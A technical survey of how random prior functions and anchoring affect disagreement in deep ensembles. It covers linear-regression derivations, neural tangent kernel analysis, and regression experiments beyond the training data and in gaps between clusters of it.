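# Random Prior Functions and Plain Deep Ensembles: Experiments on Uncertainty Away from the Training Data

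## Ensembles, random priors and how their uncertainty is measured

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task and data, each starting from different random weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread of their outputs is an estimate of uncertainty. Members should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, but ordinary training enforces only the agreement. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) addresses this problem for agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards. It gives each member a second network whose random weights never change, and the member's output is the sum of the two networks' outputs. The fixed network is called a random prior function, or additive prior. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) has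 a similar aim, but keeps each member's weights close to their own randomly drawn values.

### Lack of knowledge and noise

Someone betting on a coin may be unsure because they don't know its bias, and also because even a coin of known bias lands unpredictably. Not knowing the bias is epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the function to be learned and shrinks with more tosses. The randomness of the tosses is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the outcomes, and more tosses don't remove it. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) distinguishes the two in practice by what reduces them: more training data from the region in question should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only richer measurements of each case can reduce noise.

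An agent that mistakes noise for ignorance can make poor choices. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that already knows everything about two actions. One pays 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss, and the other always pays slightly less than 1, say 0.9. The agent should take the sure payment every time. If it samples an imagined payoff for each action and picks the higher, it will choose the coin in half of all rounds and lose 0.4 on average each time.

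Epistemic uncertainty matters most on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. They may lie far outside the data or in a gap between clusters of training points. A network returns an answer for any input of the right format, so a classifier of medical scans will still label a scan from an unfamiliar machine. Systems that raise an alarm or refer hard cases to a person usually do so when uncertainty passes a threshold. If the ensemble members agree on the unfamiliar scan, the measured uncertainty is low and nobody reviews the case. In exploration, if every member assigns zero value to an untried action, the agent has no reason to try it and never gathers the data that would correct the estimates.

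### Four ways to train an ensemble

The plainest recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Draw random initial weights for each network (they suggest five networks), show every network the whole dataset in its own shuffled order, and train each one separately. In a regression task with N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), member k can minimise the squared error of its network fₖ:

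Lₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fₖ(xᵢ))²

All members use the same loss and differ only in their random seed, hence the name seed ensemble. For classification, the loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy penalises low probability on the correct label.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues preferred networks with two outputs, a mean μₖ(x) and a noise variance σₖ²(x). Each member minimises the average over the data of ½ log σₖ²(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − μₖ(xᵢ))² / 2σₖ²(xᵢ). The ensemble's total variance at an input is the average of the σₖ², which estimates noise, plus the variance of the μₖ, which is the disagreement. A paper that reports only the total can therefore show high uncertainty on an input where the members agree completely.

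A bootstrapped ensemble varies the data as well as the seed. In the classic version each member draws N examples from the dataset with replacement, so that some examples turn up several times and others never. Each example then carries a weight wᵢₖ, the number of times member k drew it:

Lₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢₖ (yᵢ − fₖ(xᵢ))²

Other versions of the bootstrap set each example's weight to 0 or 2 by a coin toss for each member. Bootstrapping reduces the data each member trains on, to only about 63% of the distinct examples under the classic scheme. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping worsened their results, so they left it out.

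An ensemble called "bootstrapped" may not resample its data. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built an exploring agent in which each ensemble member trains on a given episode of play with probability p. On Atari video games the value of p hardly mattered, and they chose p = 1 to save computation. Every member then trains on all the data, so the agent is effectively a seed ensemble whose members share most of their layers. Osband and colleagues reported that random initialisation kept these members diverse enough, but warned that it would not do so everywhere. Each member also had its own moving training targets, which may have magnified small initial differences in a way that a single fixed set of labels would not.

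With an additive prior, member k predicts

fₖ(x) + β pₖ(x)

where pₖ is a network with frozen random weights and β, the prior scale, sets how much it contributes. The procedure is to draw starting weights for fₖ, draw pₖ separately, reweight the data if bootstrapping, and then train fₖ alone so that the sum fits:

Lₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢₖ (yᵢ − fₖ(xᵢ) − β pₖ(xᵢ))²

Without bootstrapping, all the weights equal 1. Suppose the target at some training input is 2. A member whose scaled prior outputs 0.5 there must learn fₖ = 1.5, and one whose scaled prior outputs −1 must learn fₖ = 3. Both then predict 2. At an input far from the data, no target forces fₖ to compensate for the prior, so the two predictions can differ.

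The anchored ensemble of Pearce and colleagues leaves the output alone and acts on the weights. Each member draws an anchor aₖ, one random value for every weight, and pays a penalty for moving away from it:

Lₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fₖ(xᵢ))² + (1/N) Σⱼ (σ²/s²)(θₖⱼ − aₖⱼ)²

Here θₖⱼ is the j-th weight of member k, σ² is the noise variance of the outcomes, and s is the spread of the anchor draws, which is in effect this method's prior scale. The original method allows a different spread for each weight. A larger s moves the anchors apart and weakens the pull towards them. Ordinary weight decay has the same form with every anchor at zero. Pearce and colleagues found that it made members more alike by drawing them all towards one solution. They also got better results when members started training from weights other than their anchors.

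The term "random-prior ensemble" covers both additive priors and anchoring. The two are equivalent in linear regression with Gaussian noise, provided each member also gets its own noisy copy of the targets. They are not equivalent in neural networks, because a penalty on millions of weights constrains the output only indirectly.

### One contrast under several names

Papers that compare ensembles with and without random priors usually use different names for them. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built on synthetic classification problems, calls the version without priors "ensemble" and the version with them "ensemble+", as does *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses the suffixes P for prior, B for bootstrapping and N for neither. The 2018 paper on randomised priors uses BS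 for the bootstrap alone, BSR for the bootstrap with weights regularised towards a random draw, and BSP for the bootstrap with an additive prior. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) names its ensembles after the type of prior network, either an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP) or a random Fourier network (RFN), which sums cosine waves of random frequency.

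| Source | Seed ensemble | Bootstrapped, no prior | Additive prior | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | deep ensemble | bagging | – | – |
| Osband and colleagues, 2018 | ensemble | BS | BSP (bootstrapped) | BSR (bootstrapped) |
| Pearce and colleagues | unconstrained | – | – | anchored |
| Osband and colleagues, 2021 | ensemble | – | ensemble+ (bootstrapping tuned) | – |
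| Dwaracherla and colleagues | ensemble-N | – | ensemble-P; ensemble-BP (bootstrapped) | – |
| Diaz-Bone and colleagues | – | Boot-Ens | ENN-Ens-MLP; ENN-Ens-RFN | – |

Some of these pairs isolate the effect of the prior better than others. Ensemble-N and ensemble-P differ only in the prior, and BS and BSP both bootstrap. The testbed paper describes ensemble and ensemble+ as identical apart from the prior function, but it lists bootstrapping as a tuned setting only for ensemble+, so some of the gap between them could come from bootstrapping. BSR differs slightly from the anchored ensemble of Pearce and colleagues because it pulls each member back to its own initial weights, which they found less effective.

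### Measuring disagreement

Take an ensemble of only two members, so that the standard deviation of their predictions is half the gap between them. It meets two familiar inputs and two OOD inputs:

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | True value | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| B (familiar) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
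| C (OOD) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| D (OOD) | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

The variance across members, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 0.16 at D and 0.01 at A. Each variance describes only one input, so judging a method requires a score over many inputs.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. D scores higher than both A and B, while C scores higher than A but lower than B. The OOD input therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

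The error correlation measures whether the ensemble members disagree more where the prediction is further from the truth. The Pearson correlation between the standard deviation and error columns is about 0.26, which is weak, mainly because the members disagree rather little on the input with the largest error.

In practice, a method can do well on one score and badly on the other. Diaz-Bone and colleagues took eight standard regression datasets, withheld the middle third of the data along one input variable to serve as the unfamiliar region, and averaged the results. The bootstrapped ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.734 and an error correlation of 0.304. The ensemble with MLP priors reached 0.749 and 0.177, so it was slightly better at flagging the gap but clearly worse at tracking the size of the errors. Their design may explain part of this result. The network that learns to cancel the frozen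 prior was trained on the inputs without their labels, and a separate network made the predictions, so the disagreement reflected where the inputs lay but not how hard the targets were to fit. Their AUROC is also narrower than usual because it counts only OOD points with larger errors than 90% of familiar points.

Neither score depends on the overall magnitude of the standard deviations. If every standard deviation in the example is divided by a thousand, the AUROC is still 0.75 and the correlation still 0.26. If the disagreements at B and C are swapped, so that B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.3, the AUROC rises to a perfect 1, but the error at C is still ten times the disagreement there. Jain and Bates point out that OOD detection often depends only on the order of the inputs.

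Whether that is enough depends on the use. A hospital that sends its hundred most uncertain scans to a specialist needs only the order. But an error bar that is ten times too short is misleading, and an alarm with a threshold of 1 would not go off for any of the four inputs above. Thompson sampling, an exploration method that draws one member at random and acts as if it were right, also depends on the size of the uncertainty, because an untried action can be chosen only if some member predicts a higher value for it than for the best known alternative. Log-likelihood scores depend on size too, because they are calculated from the predicted probabilities. Benchmarks such as the testbed apply these scores to joint predictions, which cover the outcomes of several inputs together.

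### The disagreement about seeds

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues held that random initialisation and shuffling were enough in practice, and later evidence partly supports them. Jain and Bates trained ensembles on resampled versions of four classification datasets and split the epistemic uncertainty into a part due to seeds and a part due to resampling. The resampling part was about 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 66% as large on a set of 900 skin-lesion images. Neither part includes the variation that a random prior would add.

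Dwaracherla and colleagues, however, observe that a seed ensemble fails in linear regression. The loss has a single minimum and every member reaches it, so disagreement is zero at every input, however few data there are. Neural networks have many minima, so different seeds can lead to different solutions, but their ensembles can fail in a similar way. In an example from Osband and colleagues, eleven training points run from x = −1 to x = 1, with targets of 0 except for a 5 at the right-hand end. A seed ensemble fits all eleven points and shows almost no disagreement anywhere, a failure called collapse. Bootstrapping restores disagreement to the right of the data, where predictions depend on whether a member's sample included the 5. It has no effect to the left, because the nearby targets are 0 in every sample.

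A random prior is meant to fill that gap, since its variation does not come from the data. Experiments can test whether it does so in networks of realistic size, and whether the extra disagreement improves detection, prediction or decisions. The second test matters because a prior scaled up until it overwhelmed the data would also make the ensemble members disagree.

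## How a random prior keeps ensemble members apart

In linear regression, algebra gives exactly how much the members of each kind of ensemble disagree, and Bayes' rule gives how much they should. Bayes' rule starts from a prior distribution, which describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Conditioning on the data gives the posterior distribution, whose spread is the remaining epistemic uncertainty. The members of an ideal ensemble would be random draws from the posterior.

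### Drawing from the posterior by training

Suppose that each outcome is y = θ·x plus normal noise of variance σ², and that each weight in θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance s². If the training inputs form the rows of a matrix X, the posterior covariance of the weights is

(XᵀX/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term in the brackets is the information in the data, and the second is the information in the prior. More information in some direction means less variance there.

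Lemma 3 of Osband and colleagues turns this formula into a training procedure. For each member, draw a weight vector a from the prior, and add fresh normal noise of variance σ² to every target to get ỹᵢ. Then solve either of these problems:

Anchored: θ = argmin over θ of Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + (σ²/s²)‖θ − a‖²

Additive: θ = a + argmin over φ of Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − a·xᵢ − φ·xᵢ)² + (σ²/s²)‖φ‖²

In the additive version, a·x is the frozen prior function and φ holds the trained weights. Both versions give an exact draw from the posterior.

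To see why, write out the solution of the anchored problem:

θ = (XᵀX/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹ (Xᵀỹ/σ² + a/s²)

The random terms on the right are the noise in the targets and the draw a, which contribute covariances of XᵀX/σ² and I/s² to the second bracket. These add up to the matrix in the first bracket, so multiplying by its inverse on both sides makes the covariance of θ exactly the posterior covariance. Substituting θ = a + φ gives the additive version.

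The idea is older than deep ensembles. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace it to a 1991 astrophysics paper on random fields. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits Papandreou and Yuille (2010) with the version for linear models, called "sample-then-optimise". *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that this method amounts to drawing a sample from the prior and adding a correction fitted to noisy residuals, which is close to how an additive prior works in practice.

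Dwaracherla and colleagues extend the result to noise that varies between inputs. They state in Proposition 1 that if the target noise and random anchors match the true noise and the true prior, each ensemble member is an exact draw from the posterior. A small ensemble still gives only a rough estimate of the posterior's spread. With five members, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the variance.

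Proposition 2 shows that in linear regression, the members of a seed ensemble trained without target noise or random anchors collapse to identical weights if their shared loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point.

### Two weights and nine observations

Suppose a model has two weights, each with prior variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. The ridge penalty σ²/s², which multiplies the squared weights in the loss, is then 1. All nine training observations are at x = (1, 0), so they give nine measurements of the first weight and none of the second. Adding the information from the data to that from the prior gives 9 + 1 = 10 for the first weight and 0 + 1 = 1 for the second, so the posterior variances are 0.1 and 1.

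| Ensemble (ridge penalty 1 throughout) | Variance of first weight | Variance of second weight |
|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.1 | 1 |
| Seeds only | 0 | 0 |
| Target noise only | 0.09 | 0 |
| Random prior only | 0.01 | 1 |
| Random prior and target noise | 0.1 | 1 |
| Random prior with ten times the variance, no target noise | 0.1 | 10 |

Target noise supplies most of the variance in the direction that the data cover. The random prior supplies the rest, and all of the variance in the other direction. This is the linear counterpart of the eleven-point example, where bootstrapping made ensemble members disagree only on the side where the data varied.

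Suppose the nine targets average 2 and there is no target noise. Two members with anchors (0.5, 1.2) and (−1, −0.7) then train to weights (1.85, 1.2) and (1.7, −0.7). The gap between their first weights shrinks from 1.5 to 0.15, while their second weights don't change. At x = (1, 0) the members predict 1.85 and 1.7, and at x = (0, 1) they predict 1.2 and −0.7. With an additive prior, the first member keeps (0.5, 1.2) frozen and learns φ = (1.35, 0), and the two sum to the same final weights.

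The anchored ensembles of Pearce and colleagues add no noise to the targets, so they match the row with a random prior only. Pearce and colleagues prove that this version generally underestimates the variance but is exact for extrapolation parameters, which are weights that have no effect on the training loss but may still affect new predictions. The second weight is one of these. In this example, leaving out the noise doesn't make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because the variance at (0, 1) is 100 times the variance at (1, 0), when the correct ratio is 10. However, the error bars near the data are too small, with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of about 0.32.

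Using a larger prior variance instead of target noise also inflates the second weight's variance tenfold. Pearce and colleagues derive the anchor variances that would make the noiseless version exact, which in this example are 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Choosing them requires knowing in advance how much the data will constrain each weight, which they consider infeasible in all but the simplest models.

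Dwaracherla and colleagues put a lower bound on the error when the same scale is used in every direction. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior to the ensemble's distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match. In the two-weight model, the best single anchor variance is 5.5. The weights then have variances of 0.055, about half the correct value, and 5.5, more than five times the correct value, and the divergence is 0.55. With the original anchor variance of 1, the divergence is 3.35.

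If the inputs cover all directions evenly and the noise is constant, multiplying the anchor variance by a single factor, 1 + Ns²/σ², gives nearly the right answer when the number of observations N is large. That factor grows with N, so someone would have to retune it as data arrive. If the noise is close to zero, leaving it out of the targets hardly matters.

These figures all use a fixed ridge penalty of 1. In the usual anchored loss, the penalty is σ²/s², so raising s² to 10 also cuts the penalty to 0.1. The first weight's variance then falls to about 0.001, while the second's still rises to 10. Widening the anchors this way makes members agree more on familiar inputs and disagree more elsewhere.

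### Random initialisation as a prior

The seed ensemble's second weight has zero variance only because of the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, the loss does not depend on that weight, so the minima form a line and gradient descent leaves the weight at its starting value. If the starting weights have variance α², the seed ensemble ends with variance 0 in the first weight and α² in the second.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general version for linear models with more weights than observations and no noise in the targets. After training, the variance of the predictions at an input x is

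α²‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x at right angles to every training input. If the true weights came from a prior with variance τ², the correct posterior variance is τ²‖Px‖². The seed ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be far above or far below 1. Young checked the formula on a model with 60 weights and 20 observations, training ensembles of 256 members at eleven values of α between about 0.03 and 10. The median error of the formula was 1.9%, and the ensemble variance matched the true one only where α equalled τ.

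The collapse claim needs a qualification, because a seed ensemble can already contain a random prior if the starting weights persist where the data don't change them. But people normally choose the scale of the starting weights to make training run smoothly, and there's no reason for that scale to match what they believe about the function. With α = 0.1, the second weight in the example would have a variance of 0.01, a hundredth of the correct value. Someone also has to choose the prior scale β, but they can set it without changing the starting weights.

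The distinction is less sharp than the algebra suggests when the penalty is small. A learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, for example, shrink an unobserved weight by one part in ten thousand at each training step. After 1,000 steps, the weight still has about 90% of its initial value, and the ensemble has about 82% of its initial variance in that direction. Training to full convergence would bring both to zero, but practitioners often stop long before that.

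Initialisation also affects ensembles with additive priors. The algorithm that Osband and colleagues give for neural networks has no explicit penalty on the trainable part. In the two-weight model without a penalty, φ would keep its random starting value in the unobserved direction. The explicit prior would then add to the implicit one from initialisation, giving the second weight a variance of s² + α².

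Young also found that disagreement between ensemble members collapsed during training on a different kind of problem. Each task has a hidden bit, and the label to predict agrees with it 90% of the time. The observations are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, so the best possible prediction is 50%. Learning the bit would remove 0.368 of the label's 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and this 0.368 is the true epistemic uncertainty. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and measured their disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty did not change.

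In this experiment, the networks trained on the labels they had to predict, over a stream of fresh tasks, each with a new hidden bit. Every member learned to give the correct probability, 50%, so they agreed. The result shows that members can agree closely while lacking a lot of knowledge, but it doesn't test how an ensemble handles a gap in its data. An additive prior would probably not have helped, since training on the same labels would have made the trainable part cancel it.

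### What a wide seed ensemble lacks

Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, but very wide ones train almost as if they were. With so many weights, each has to move only slightly to fit the data, and the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x, θ₀) takes the place of the input x in linear regression. He and colleagues use this approximation to compare ensembles in the limit of infinite width.

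The comparison involves two kernels, which are functions that measure how strongly two inputs are related. The first, K(x, x′), is the covariance between the outputs of untrained networks at the two inputs. The second, Θ(x, x′), is the dot product of the gradients at the two inputs, and it determines how much training on one changes the prediction for the other. Its name is the neural tangent kernel. If f₀ is a member's function before training and Y holds the targets, then training to convergence on squared error gives

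f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

This is again a random function plus a correction. Where x is unlike the training inputs, Θ(x, X) is small, so the correction is small and the member stays close to its initial function. The members of a wide seed ensemble therefore do differ away from the data.

The members still disagree less than draws from the posterior would. The corrections use Θ, so each member would be an exact posterior draw only if the initial functions also had covariance Θ, but they have covariance K. The difference, Θ − K, comes from the layers before the last. A network's output is linear in its last layer, so random starting weights there work like a draw from the prior. In the linear approximation, the earlier layers contribute through their movement away from θ₀, which starts at zero for every member. This is like giving each member of the two-weight ensemble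 a random starting value for one weight and starting the other at 0 in every member.

He and colleagues put the missing part back with a frozen function added to each member:

δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·θ*

Here θ* is a second random draw of all the weights, with those of the last layer set to zero. The initial function plus δ has covariance Θ, so each trained member is an exact posterior draw in the infinite-width limit. He and colleagues also prove that, for noiseless targets, the corrected ensemble has at least as much variance at every input as a seed ensemble, which has at least as much as an ensemble that trains only its last layer. The corrected and uncorrected versions have the same average prediction.

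Random priors of the kind in Lemma 3 fall short in the same way, because their functions also have covariance K. Raising β would increase their variance but would not turn K into Θ, because the two also differ in shape. In a one-dimensional test with two hidden layers of 512 units, He and colleagues found that only the corrected ensemble matched the posterior variance they had calculated. Seed ensembles and anchored ensembles were both more confident.

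More variance does not always help, and He and colleagues say there is no general rule for when it does, because real models never match the data exactly. Their analysis also assumes that gradients barely change during training, whereas practical networks often perform well because they learn new features. The theory covers wide networks, so it does not contradict the collapse in the eleven-point example, where the networks had 20 units per layer.

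Members of a finite-width ensemble also disagree because their gradients at initialisation differ, so two members that began with the same function would still apply different corrections. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates this effect from the randomness of the initial functions and finds that either one alone produces disagreement. In the infinite-width limit, all members have the same kernel, so only the randomness of the initial functions remains.

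### Why additive and anchored priors come apart

The two halves of Lemma 3 are equivalent because adding two linear functions is the same as adding their weights (a·x + φ·x = (a + φ)·x). This is no longer true with even a single ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if the network is max(0, wx), with a prior weight of 1 and a trained weight of −1, the two functions sum to |x|, but a single network with the summed weight, 0, outputs 0 everywhere.

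Osband and colleagues found that additive priors clearly beat anchoring on exploration tasks, and they offer two explanations. First, a penalty on millions of weights only weakly constrains a network's few outputs. Second, the starting weights strongly affect how well a network trains, and in their anchored variant these weights also serve as the prior, so the initialization and the prior can't be chosen separately.

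That coupling makes the prior's scale awkward to adjust. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no bias terms multiplies its output by eight, whereas doubling β only doubles the prior function. An additive prior can also have a different architecture from the network it accompanies.

Anchoring may still keep ensemble members different in deep networks. Pearce and colleagues point out that many hidden ReLU units output 0 on every training input. The outgoing weights of these units don't affect the training loss, so they stay at each member's own anchor values. When an unfamiliar input activates such a unit, these differences affect the members' predictions. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels can be 0 in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them also stay at their anchor values. Ordinary weight decay would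 pull these weights to zero in every member.

Theoretical and experimental results conflict on where anchored members should start. He et al. start them at their anchors, partly because the linear approximation holds only near the starting weights. Pearce et al. got better results in experiments by starting them elsewhere, but their networks may have been too far from the infinite-width limit for the theoretical argument to apply.

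Additive priors can fail because the trainable part, which has to cancel the prior at the training inputs, may also cancel it elsewhere. In the two-weight model, enough observations in both directions would remove nearly all of the prior's effect, even at moderately distant inputs. Removing it is correct when the true function is linear. But if the true function is not linear and the prior functions nearly are, as those of small ReLU networks can be, members can agree far from the data without good reason. Random network distillation detects novelty by how badly a trained network imitates a frozen random one, so it also stops working if the trained network imitates well on unfamiliar inputs.

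## Regression tests outside and between the data

A regression model can lack data beyond the edge of its training inputs or in a gap between them. Most additive priors are small ReLU networks, which can make ensemble members disagree beyond the edge yet fail to do so in a gap.

### Eleven points and one spike

Osband and colleagues test ensembles on eleven points, with inputs spaced 0.2 apart from −1 to 1. Every target is 0 except the last, which is 5. Each ensemble member has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. When the members differ only in their random seed, the spread of their predictions collapses on both sides of the data.

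Bootstrapping creates disagreement on the right because some members never train on the last point, whose target is 5. If a member draws eleven points with replacement, it misses that point with probability (10/11)¹¹, or about 35%. Its targets are then all 0, and so are its predictions. If a member draws the last point, its predictions have to rise from 0 to 5 between x = 0.8 and x = 1, a slope of 25. A ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its last bend, so this member would predict 17.5 at x = 1.5. If 65% of members predict 17.5 and 35% predict 0, the standard deviation is about 8. Real members would not all fall into these two groups, since some that draw the last point miss the one at 0.8 and so have a gentler slope.

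On the left, bootstrapping can't help, because resampling zeros only gives more zeros. Adding ensemble members or changing the resampling scheme makes no difference. Osband and colleagues conclude that if an agent has only ever received zero reward, no amount of bootstrapping will lead it to predict a positive reward.

Osband and colleagues report that a random prior easily remedies the missing uncertainty, whether the prior is an additive network or a penalty that pulls the weights toward their random initial values. They show this in a plot but don't quantify it.

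Even here, the prior helps only if it or the trainable network bends beyond the data, or if training leaves the cancellation incomplete. If both functions are straight lines to the left of x = −0.8 and they cancel at −0.8 and −1, they cancel everywhere further left, and the disagreement is zero again.

### Seed ensembles that keep disagreeing

Other tests have not reproduced the collapse of the seed ensemble outside the data. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, fitted the curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x from 5,000 inputs between −1 and 2. When each network had three hidden layers of 64 units, their seed ensemble of ten networks learned the curve and had high variance outside the training range. Ensembles with additive priors behaved the same way, with or without bootstrapping.

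Pearce and colleagues also found diversity in an ensemble trained without any penalty on its weights. They trained ten networks, each with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, on 20 noisy points from a sine wave. They objected that this ensemble overfitted the data and that its spread did not reflect any chosen prior.

The targets probably explain part of the difference. The data on the left of the eleven-point test are perfectly flat, and every member can easily fit a flat line. The curve of Abbas and colleagues is steep at both ends of the range, with slopes of about 10 and 9, so slight differences in how members fit the last few points grow quickly beyond them. Width may also matter, since very wide networks keep more of their initial random functions. The eleven-point test therefore proves that a seed ensemble can collapse, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

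### Benchmark scores for anchored ensembles

Pearce and colleagues compared anchored ensembles with seed ensembles on ten real datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. For most of these, they trained five networks with 50 hidden units on a random 90% of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. The score was the negative log-likelihood. For a prediction with mean μ and total variance σ², it is

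½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

averaged over the test points, and lower is better. Pearce and colleagues took the scores for seed ensembles from the published results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They also trained a single network that assigned the same variance to every input.

| Dataset | Estimated noise variance | Seed ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Single network, constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
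| Energy | 10⁻⁷ | 1.38 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Naval | 10⁻⁷ | −5.63 | −7.17 | −6.58 |
| Yacht | 10⁻⁷ | 1.18 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Kin8nm | 0.02 | −1.20 | −1.09 | −1.17 |
| Power | 0.05 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 2.86 |
| Concrete | 0.05 | 3.06 | 2.97 | 3.08 |
| Boston | 0.08 | 2.41 | 2.52 | 2.70 |
| Protein | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Song | 0.7 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.59 |

The anchored ensembles were clearly better on Energy, Naval and Yacht, the three datasets with almost no noise. Pearce and colleagues suggest that uncertainty between data points matters more when noise is low, and that anchoring captures it well. The seed ensembles scored better on six of the other seven, sometimes by very little. On noisy data they had an advantage unrelated to priors, because each network also learned how the noise varied between inputs.

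The single network's results cast doubt on the benchmark. A single network has no disagreement between members to measure, yet it beat the seed ensembles on Energy and Naval, two of the three datasets where anchoring did best. It also beat the anchored ensemble on Energy and Kin8nm, and very narrowly on Song. Much of the advantage of anchoring on Energy and Naval could therefore come from how Pearce and colleagues set the noise variance. Yacht provides better evidence for ensembling, since the anchored ensemble scored 0.37 and the single network 1.50, although the ensemble's average prediction was also more accurate. Pearce and colleagues themselves question whether a benchmark for uncertainty is valid if constant variance does this well on it.

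Random test splits are also a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs, because the test points come from the same distribution as the training points. Moving the test points into a gap in the data would not entirely fix the problem. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, points out that log-likelihood measures how well the uncertainty matches variation in the data, not whether it rises where data are scarce. If a model's prediction in a gap is off by only 0.1, its negative log-likelihood is −0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.92, which is much worse, with a standard deviation of 1. The wider error bar may have been sensible given the missing data, but the function happened to be smooth there.

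A direct comparison with exact Bayesian inference avoids this problem. Pearce and colleagues ran this comparison on the Boston housing data, using a Gaussian process as the reference. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose posterior has an exact formula, and theirs corresponded to an infinitely wide ReLU network. Adding networks to the anchored ensemble and widening them moved its predictions closer to the reference, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

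### Errors where data are plentiful

Disagreement between ensemble members can also fail to reveal errors inside the training range. When Abbas and colleagues replaced the three-layer networks with a single hidden layer of 2,048 or 64 units, no method fitted the whole curve. The ensembles' variance did not reflect these errors, even with additive priors or with priors and bootstrapping combined.

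With 5,000 points on a range of length 3, all the members learn much the same imperfect fit. Bootstrapping makes little difference because every resample still covers the curve densely. An additive prior also makes little difference if the trainable network can cancel it over the data, because every member then approximates the target in the same way. More data would not reduce the error, but a larger or better-trained network could. A layer of 2,048 ReLU units has more than enough bends to trace this curve, so at that size the failure probably came from training rather than limited capacity.

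Abbas and colleagues found that a network that learns a noise variance for each input did flag these errors. The targets contained no noise, but the loss divides the squared error by the variance, so a larger variance reduces the loss wherever the mean is badly wrong. Seed ensembles built with the original recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues include such an output, so their total variance can reveal errors that disagreement among their members misses.

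The pattern was similar on Acrobot, a simulated two-link robot, where the networks predicted the next state from the current state and action. Abbas and colleagues trained 20 networks with only four hidden units each, without random priors. As training went on, the members' disagreement became a worse indicator of the squared error, while the learned noise variance became a better one. The sum of the two correlated most strongly with the error throughout training.

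### Why ReLU priors disappear in gaps

In a gap, training data on both sides give each member's trainable network more guidance on how to cancel the prior. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this case with smooth random functions on the interval from 0 to 10. The training inputs formed three clusters of 50 points, each at most 0.2 wide. Between the clusters, the bootstrapped ensemble and the ensemble with ReLU priors were both confident but inaccurate.

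Diaz-Bone and colleagues explain the second failure by plotting some of the ReLU priors, which are almost straight lines over the whole interval. A ReLU unit with input weight w and bias b bends only at x = −b/w. If all biases are zero, every bend in the network is at x = 0, and the function is exactly linear for positive inputs. Networks commonly start with zero or small biases, so bends far from zero are rare.

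Suppose one member's prior is 0.5x + 1 and there are clusters at x = 2 and x = 8. The trainable network has to output −2 at the first cluster and −5 at the second. If it joins these values with a straight line, the line is −0.5x − 1, which also cancels the prior at x = 5. Every other member cancels its own prior in the same way, so the random part vanishes from all of them.

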